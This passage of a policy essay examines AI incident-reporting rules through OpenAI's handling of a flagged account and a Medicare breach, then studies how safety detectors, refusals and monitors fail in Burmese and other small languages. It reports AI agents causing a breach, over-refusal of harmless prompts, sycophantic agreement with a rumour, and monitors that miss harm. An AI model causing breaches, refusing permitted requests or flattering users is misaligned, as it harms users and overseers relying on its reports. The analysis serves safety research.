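OpenAI told the government late in the Medicare case, and in an earlier case it decided not to tell the police at all. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI later confirmed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. It had considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and that some wanted to alert the police. British Columbia's government said that OpenAI met one of its officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the account. Later that month the company told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon,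 that it had changed its criteria and would now refer such an account to the police.

Privacy is a strong argument for a high threshold. People tell chatbots about violent fantasies, draft crime novels with them and say things in anger, and a visit from armed police can traumatize or endanger someone who was never going to hurt anybody. Most of the people flagged could also be innocent. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 800 million users are planning an attack, and software flags 90% of them, along with one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag 72 attackers and about 80,000 other people, or about 1,100 innocent users for each attacker. A worldwide rule would also require the company to decide which police forces to trust, because Myanmar's army, for example, would want to identify people who ask a chatbot how to fight it.

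These are good reasons not to send every flagged conversation to the police. They are weaker in this case, because employees had already reviewed the account and thought it alarming enough to ban. OpenAI could have kept a high threshold for referring conversations flagged only by software and set a lower one for cases that worried its reviewers. Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later.

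### The reporting rules in December 2026

Four sets of rules in the United States and Europe come closest to a duty to report AI incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it but Meta refused. The code describes how companies can meet their legal duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a duty that applies whether or not they sign.

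| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who is told | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | In force since 1 January 2026 |
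| RAISE Act | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | The authority in the EU country where it happened | Start date was August 2026, but in May lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027 |
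| EU code of practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In use since August 2025; the EU has been able to enforce the underlying duty since August 2026 |

### Applying the rules to the Medicare breach

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to notify Australia. The breach injured nobody, so it falls outside most of California's definition, and nothing published suggests that the model deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Before the Medicare breach became public, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover" the misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents then in the news. OpenAI was developing a voluntary framework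 for reporting such incidents, which Johnston thought would have limits.

New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition has the same gap. Article 73 of the EU AI Act did not apply because the model was not a high-risk system on the European market and the incident happened in Australia.

The code of practice comes closest to requiring a report, since its cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks. But European law regulates models that companies put on the market, and OpenAI did not intend to release this one, so the company could argue that the duty did not apply. Even if the duty did apply, the notice would have gone to officials in Brussels, who had no clear obligation to pass it on to the Australian government.

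The rules mostly require developers to report incidents to the regulator that governs them, or to one where they sell their products. That makes sense if the purpose is to supervise companies, but it does not help an agency on another continent that needs to repair its website. A duty to also warn the owner of an affected system would be simple to write, and OpenAI had the address of a public inbox from the start.

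If the rules had applied, their deadlines would have required earlier notice. Counting from 12 August, New York's deadline would have been 15 August, the EU code's 17 August and California's 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The deadlines would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because they run only from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

### Harm with no starting date

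Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar would have been even harder to fit into these rules. Its ranking software in 2017 was not a frontier model and would not ordinarily count as a high-risk system under the EU Act, but the definitions would fit poorly even if they covered every kind of software. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model committing a crime without human oversight. The list does not include spreading rumours over years that make a massacre easier to carry out.

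Suppose posts on a platform helped start 40 riots in five years, and two people died in each, as two did in Mandalay in 2014. Eighty people would be dead, but no single riot would come near the threshold of 50.

The European definition is broader, because it includes incidents in which a system "directly or indirectly leads to" a death. A company must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. This works for a medical device that fails during an operation. For a ranking system, the company could say of each riot that it probably had another cause, and might be right each time. If there were a 10% chance that the ranking had contributed to any given riot, and the riots were independent, the chance that it had contributed to at least one of the 40 would be

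$$1 - 0.9^{40} \approx 0.985$$

The company could be almost certain that its system had helped to cause a riot but have none to report because it couldn't tell which one. It would also have little reason to investigate, since the duty would begin only when it knew of an incident, and the easiest way to avoid the duty would be not to look. Facebook did not count how much hatred its users in Myanmar saw, so it would have had nothing to disclose even under a strict deadline.

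To catch harm of this kind, a law has to require measurement at fixed intervals, whether or not anything appears to have gone wrong. The EU already does this for the largest social media platforms, including Facebook. Since 2023, its Digital Services Act has required them to assess each year whether their services, including their ranking systems, endanger things such as public security and fundamental rights, and to pay for an independent audit. The companies write the assessments themselves and can judge themselves too leniently, but they must do the assessments even when no particular death has prompted them. A similar duty for chatbots could require quarterly figures like OpenAI's estimates of users in distress, broken down by country and language.

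Such reports also avoid some of the argument over blame. A court deciding whether Meta is liable has to consider Section 230 and what would have happened without the ranking. A regulator who read that views of violent posts in one country had tripled in six months could ask for more reviewers there without resolving either issue. However, the Digital Services Act covers only risks within the EU, so it would not have required Facebook to count what its users saw in Myanmar.

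## Testing and monitoring chatbots in Burmese and other small languages

A duty to report harm separately for each language would achieve little if developers could not recognize harm in languages their staff do not read. Developers are better placed to do this than Facebook was in 2017, when it had no Burmese classifier, because general-purpose models can now read Burmese and machine translation has improved. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, used Google Translate to translate more than 1,700 English prompts into Burmese and back. They used software to measure how closely the results matched the originals in meaning, with 100 meaning identical. The harmful prompts scored about 92, compared with 95 for German.

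An engineer in California can therefore get the gist of a complaint in Burmese without waiting for a contractor in Dublin. But translation helps only after the company has found the dangerous conversation among millions, which requires a detector that works in Burmese.

### Detectors tested on Burmese

The most direct evidence comes from *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers translated 600 pairs of prompts and replies from existing English safety tests into seven Southeast Asian languages, including Burmese, and had bilingual annotators correct the translations. They then tested about twenty detectors, which had to label each prompt safe or harmful. Some were classifiers built for this purpose, and others were ordinary language models instructed to do the same job.

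The researchers scored the detectors partly by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect detector scores 100. These are some of the results for prompts:

| Detector | F1, English | F1, Burmese | Harmless prompts flagged, English | Harmless prompts flagged, Burmese |
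|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 84.5 | 79.9 | 34.7% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 84.6 | 78.3 | 44.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 84.1 | 69.2 | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 80.4 | 17.4 | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 44.8 | 8.2 | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.1 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0% |

OpenAI Moderation, a service that other developers use to screen text, flagged nothing in Burmese. GPT-OSS, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, did almost as well in Burmese as in English. A company can therefore offer a detector that fails in Burmese even when it has a model that works in the language. The test does not show what OpenAI uses to monitor ChatGPT.

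If a detector raises few false alarms, its precision is close to 1 and its F1 score is roughly $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is recall. ShieldGemma 2B's score of 8.2 out of 100 therefore implies that it caught about 4% of the harmful prompts in Burmese, compared with about 30% in English. The smaller Llama Guard caught about 10% in Burmese.

Part of the problem is the threshold for flagging prompts. A detector gives each prompt a probability of being harmful, and companies usually flag anything above 0.5. Tasawong and colleagues found that larger versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard did best with a threshold of about 0.1. A lower threshold would not have fixed OpenAI Moderation, because its scores barely separated harmful Burmese prompts from harmless ones.

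Harmful replies to safe prompts were harder to catch. The larger Llama Guard misclassified more than 99% of these pairs, often labeling both the prompt and the reply safe. A monitor with this weakness could easily miss a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, because the user hasn't asked for anything forbidden.

### Local knowledge and local prejudice

The same benchmark suggests that translating everything into English and using an English detector would help with only part of the problem, even though translation has improved. Tasawong and colleagues also wrote prompts about things people should not do in each country, and tested them in both English and the local language. GPT-4o's score for separating harmful prompts from the rest was 95 on the general English prompts, but 65 on the country-specific prompts in English and 60 in the local languages. (This measure is different from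 F1, but 100 is again perfect.) The lack of local knowledge mattered far more than the language. For example, "daytime hyenas" was an insult for Tigrayans during the war in Ethiopia, but its English translation, though accurate, reads like a remark about animals.

Annotators disagreed more about these prompts than about the general ones, so some of the detectors' apparent errors are differences of opinion. In one example, a user asks for a blog post telling people in Myanmar that it is acceptable to criticize Buddhism or religious beliefs. The annotators labelled this unsafe, and one called it "obviously harmful". A court in Myanmar took a similar view of the writer Htin Lin Oo's speech against religious hatred. A detector trained on such labels might suppress speech by people who object to religious hatred.

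The benchmark covers none of Myanmar's other languages, and good material is scarce even in Burmese. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which describes a detector built for Southeast Asia, reports that most of the low-quality samples in its data were in Burmese, and that the Burmese text sometimes switched to Thai or English.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

A chatbot can also prevent harm by refusing a dangerous request. Aziz and colleagues gave three small open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages. The table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts that each model refused, in that order.

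| Model | English | Burmese | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 / 0.4 | 29.5 / 8.4 | 4.4 / 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.9 / 2.0 | 54.9 / 3.8 | 72.7 / 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7 / 0.4 | 40.2 / 8.0 | 9.8 / 7.0 |

In Amharic, Qwen refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. Another model judged which replies were refusals. People checked 600 of its decisions and agreed with 92.5% of them, but most of its mistakes were replies it had wrongly counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates for harmful requests may be even lower.

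These models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading chatbots, so their scores are weak evidence of what a ChatGPT user in Yangon would get today. The larger commercial models in *SEA-SafeguardBench* did much better. GPT-4.1 gave safe replies to 98.9% of the general prompts in English and an average of 98.4% in the seven regional languages. Its Burmese score must have been at least 88.8%, which is what that average would imply if it had scored 100% in the other six. On prompts about local topics written by people from the region, it gave safe replies to 86.7% in English and 81.8% in the regional languages.

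Those results depend on the judges, though. For the general prompts, Tasawong and colleagues used the larger Llama Guard to decide which replies were safe. That model was much worse at recognizing harmful prompts in Burmese than in English. If it was also worse at recognizing harmful replies, some of the 98.4% reflects harmful replies it missed.

Newer models still have this problem. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, tested 18 leading models with 879 prompts in Bengali, which has far more speakers than Burmese. They judged 14.7% of the replies strictly harmful. Language alone does not explain that figure, because the switch from English to Bengali was not the strongest influence they found. Frontier models used as judges failed on nearly half of the Bengali cases, so a developer relying on one would not have known how many replies were harmful.

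A chatbot that refuses too often also does harm, because it keeps people from ordinary information. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of South Asian languages, reports that one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. A company that measured only how rarely its chatbot gave harmful replies might count those refusals as a success.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that refusal tests also miss conversations in which a model goes along with a user's dangerous premise. Someone in Mandalay might repeat a rumour that local Muslims are planning an attack and ask how to protect his family. If the model gives him sensible advice about locks, it breaks no rule, but it also confirms the rumour.

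### The joint test led by Singapore

Government bodies have begun to test chatbots in multiple languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise led by Singapore in which AI safety institutes and other public offices tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Native speakers checked the translations, and people reviewed the models' replies. The languages included Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, but not Burmese or Amharic.

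The results were fairly reassuring about the models. The share of acceptable replies in every other language was within about 10 to 15% of the share in English, and in the privacy tests the models did worse in English than in the other languages. But the institutes ran most tests only once and had few annotators for most languages. Some replies were also too garbled to judge. For example, when asked in Telugu about a man in Yokohama, a model rambled about his career as a film star, then switched to English and discussed Reese Witherspoon.

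The most useful finding was about automatic judging, which developers need because people cannot read millions of replies. The institutes compared a third model's verdicts with those of human annotators. The verdicts differed by more than five percent in six of the ten languages, by 15.0% in Telugu and by 18.9% in Japanese. Japanese is a widely used language with plenty of digital text, which evidently does not guarantee a reliable judge. The verdicts differed most often when a reply opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the model classified it as acceptable because of the warning.

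### Which languages developers report

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that safety training can weaken in other languages, particularly small ones. Developers have been slow to address this in their published safety reports. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers and the reports for 24 leading models. Twenty of the models handled many languages, but only five of the reports described any multilingual safety work.

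A more recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic tested the model's replies to harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. In its consumer app, the model avoided helping with 99.53% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 0.34% of harmless ones. Without the app's standing instructions, it avoided helping with 94.67% of harmful requests.

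Each percentage combines results from all seven languages. If every language had the same number of prompts, a model could score 94.67% overall with 100% in six languages and only 63% in the seventh. Such a large gap is unlikely, because *Section 8*, an outside summary of the company's card for a model from April, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages. But none of these figures measures performance in Burmese.

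Anthropic tests ability in more languages than it tests safety. It gave the model an exam-style test of general knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, and reported an average of 94.0%. A model could score only 53% in one language and still reach that average by scoring 95% in the other 41. The test includes Amharic but, as Aziz and colleagues note, not Burmese. Researchers can now measure general ability in Burmese with a separate benchmark, *BURMESE-SAN* (2026).

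Reports on chatbots already in use are even vaguer about language. For example, OpenAI estimated how many users were in distress but gave no separate figure for any country or language.

Yong and colleagues make a case for reporting a chatbot's result in its worst language as well as its average across languages. Schools, clinics and governments deciding whether to rely on the chatbot would learn the most from the worst-language figure. Publishing it could also show malicious users which language to write in. That risk is a fair reason to withhold the details of particular weaknesses, but not the figure itself, since malicious users can try a few languages for themselves in an afternoon.

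### Why an empty dashboard is weak evidence

Suppose that people have 100,000 conversations with a chatbot in Burmese in a month, and ten are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall would raise nine alerts on average. With 5% recall, about what ShieldGemma 2B managed on Burmese prompts, it would raise half an alert on average. If it catches or misses each conversation independently, the chance that it raises none is

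$$(1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.60$$

A monitor with 90% recall would have a one in ten billion chance of missing all ten harmful conversations. Both monitors could show an empty dashboard, but only this one's would give the company useful information. If the weak monitor flagged nothing, a manager who had thought ten harmful conversations and none equally likely should lower the probability of harm only from 50% to 37%.

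The conversations may not be independent. If all ten rely on the same new insult, a monitor will probably catch either all of them or none, and the chance that it catches none rises to 95%. This is a realistic worry because people spreading a rumour tend to use the same words.

A real monitor would also raise false alarms, about 100 a month if it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand. Because alerts kept arriving, the company might conclude that Burmese was well covered. If every alert turned out to be a mistake, it might also conclude that Burmese users were harmless.

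### Measuring recall before launch

Before relying on a monitor, a developer can measure its recall in each language by paying native speakers to write harmful conversations and counting how many the monitor catches. Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 annotators across the region at $18 an hour. At that rate, 400 test conversations would cost $3,600 if each took half an hour to write and check, and would be enough to estimate recall to within about five percentage points. Testing a hundred languages would cost $360,000. Recruitment and management would add to this, but the total would still be small for a company that trains frontier models.

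Improving a weak detector may also take little new data. In Aziz and colleagues' experiments, the models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests in small languages, even when the models answered both. A detector based on this activity often improved after the researchers adjusted its threshold using one or two examples of each kind of request in the new language. The improvement varied between models, and detectors for Llama usually stayed weak in Burmese.

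Harmful test conversations may be easier for a monitor to catch than real ones, so a developer also has to check the monitor on real conversations after launch. Reading a random sample is inefficient when harmful conversations are rare. If ten in 100,000 were harmful, someone who read 5,000 at random would have about a 60% chance of finding none. It would be better to read mostly conversations flagged by a second, oversensitive detector, plus a smaller random sample of the rest. Because staff would be reading private conversations, the developer would need to remove names and limit who could see them.

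### Local testers and paid partners

Translated tests cover only dangers that someone has already thought of in English. Local testers can look for others. In late 2024, Singapore and the organization Humane Intelligence ran a multilingual exercise like this for the Asia-Pacific region, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*. The labels on criticism of Buddhism show why the choice of testers matters. A panel for Myanmar should include Muslims and members of other minorities, and the company should read the testers' disagreements instead of settling them all by majority vote.

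Testers usually leave when the test ends, so a developer also needs people who can warn it of problems later. The main argument for paying them is that Facebook relied on volunteers in Myanmar. Yet payment alone would not have saved Meareg Amare in Ethiopia, because partners told Facebook's staff about the posts about him and the staff left them up. A useful contract would set a deadline for answering warnings and name someone who can act on them.

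Partners would also see less than the Myanmar activists did, because conversations with a chatbot are private. Doctors, teachers and crisis line workers are more likely to encounter people harmed by a chatbot, so a developer should recruit them as well. In Myanmar, working for an American company could put any of these partners in danger from the army, and some would reasonably decline.

### Delaying a launch

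Delaying a launch in Burmese has greater drawbacks than the other remedies, mostly for users. A chatbot that can explain a medicine label or a land contract in Burmese is valuable in a country with few doctors and lawyers. If a developer blocked the language, some people would turn to small open models, and the ones that Aziz and colleagues tested refused only 30 to 55% of harmful requests in Burmese. There may also be no launch to delay, because a model trained on internet text can answer in Burmese even if the company has not announced support for it.

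A developer could instead hold back particular features, such as long-term memory or companion characters, in languages where it does not know its monitor's recall. Translation and everyday questions would stay available while native speakers spent a few weeks on the test. A few weeks and a few thousand dollars are reasonable to spend on finding out whether the monitor works in the language at all, though it would be hard to justify withholding a useful product for years over a small risk.
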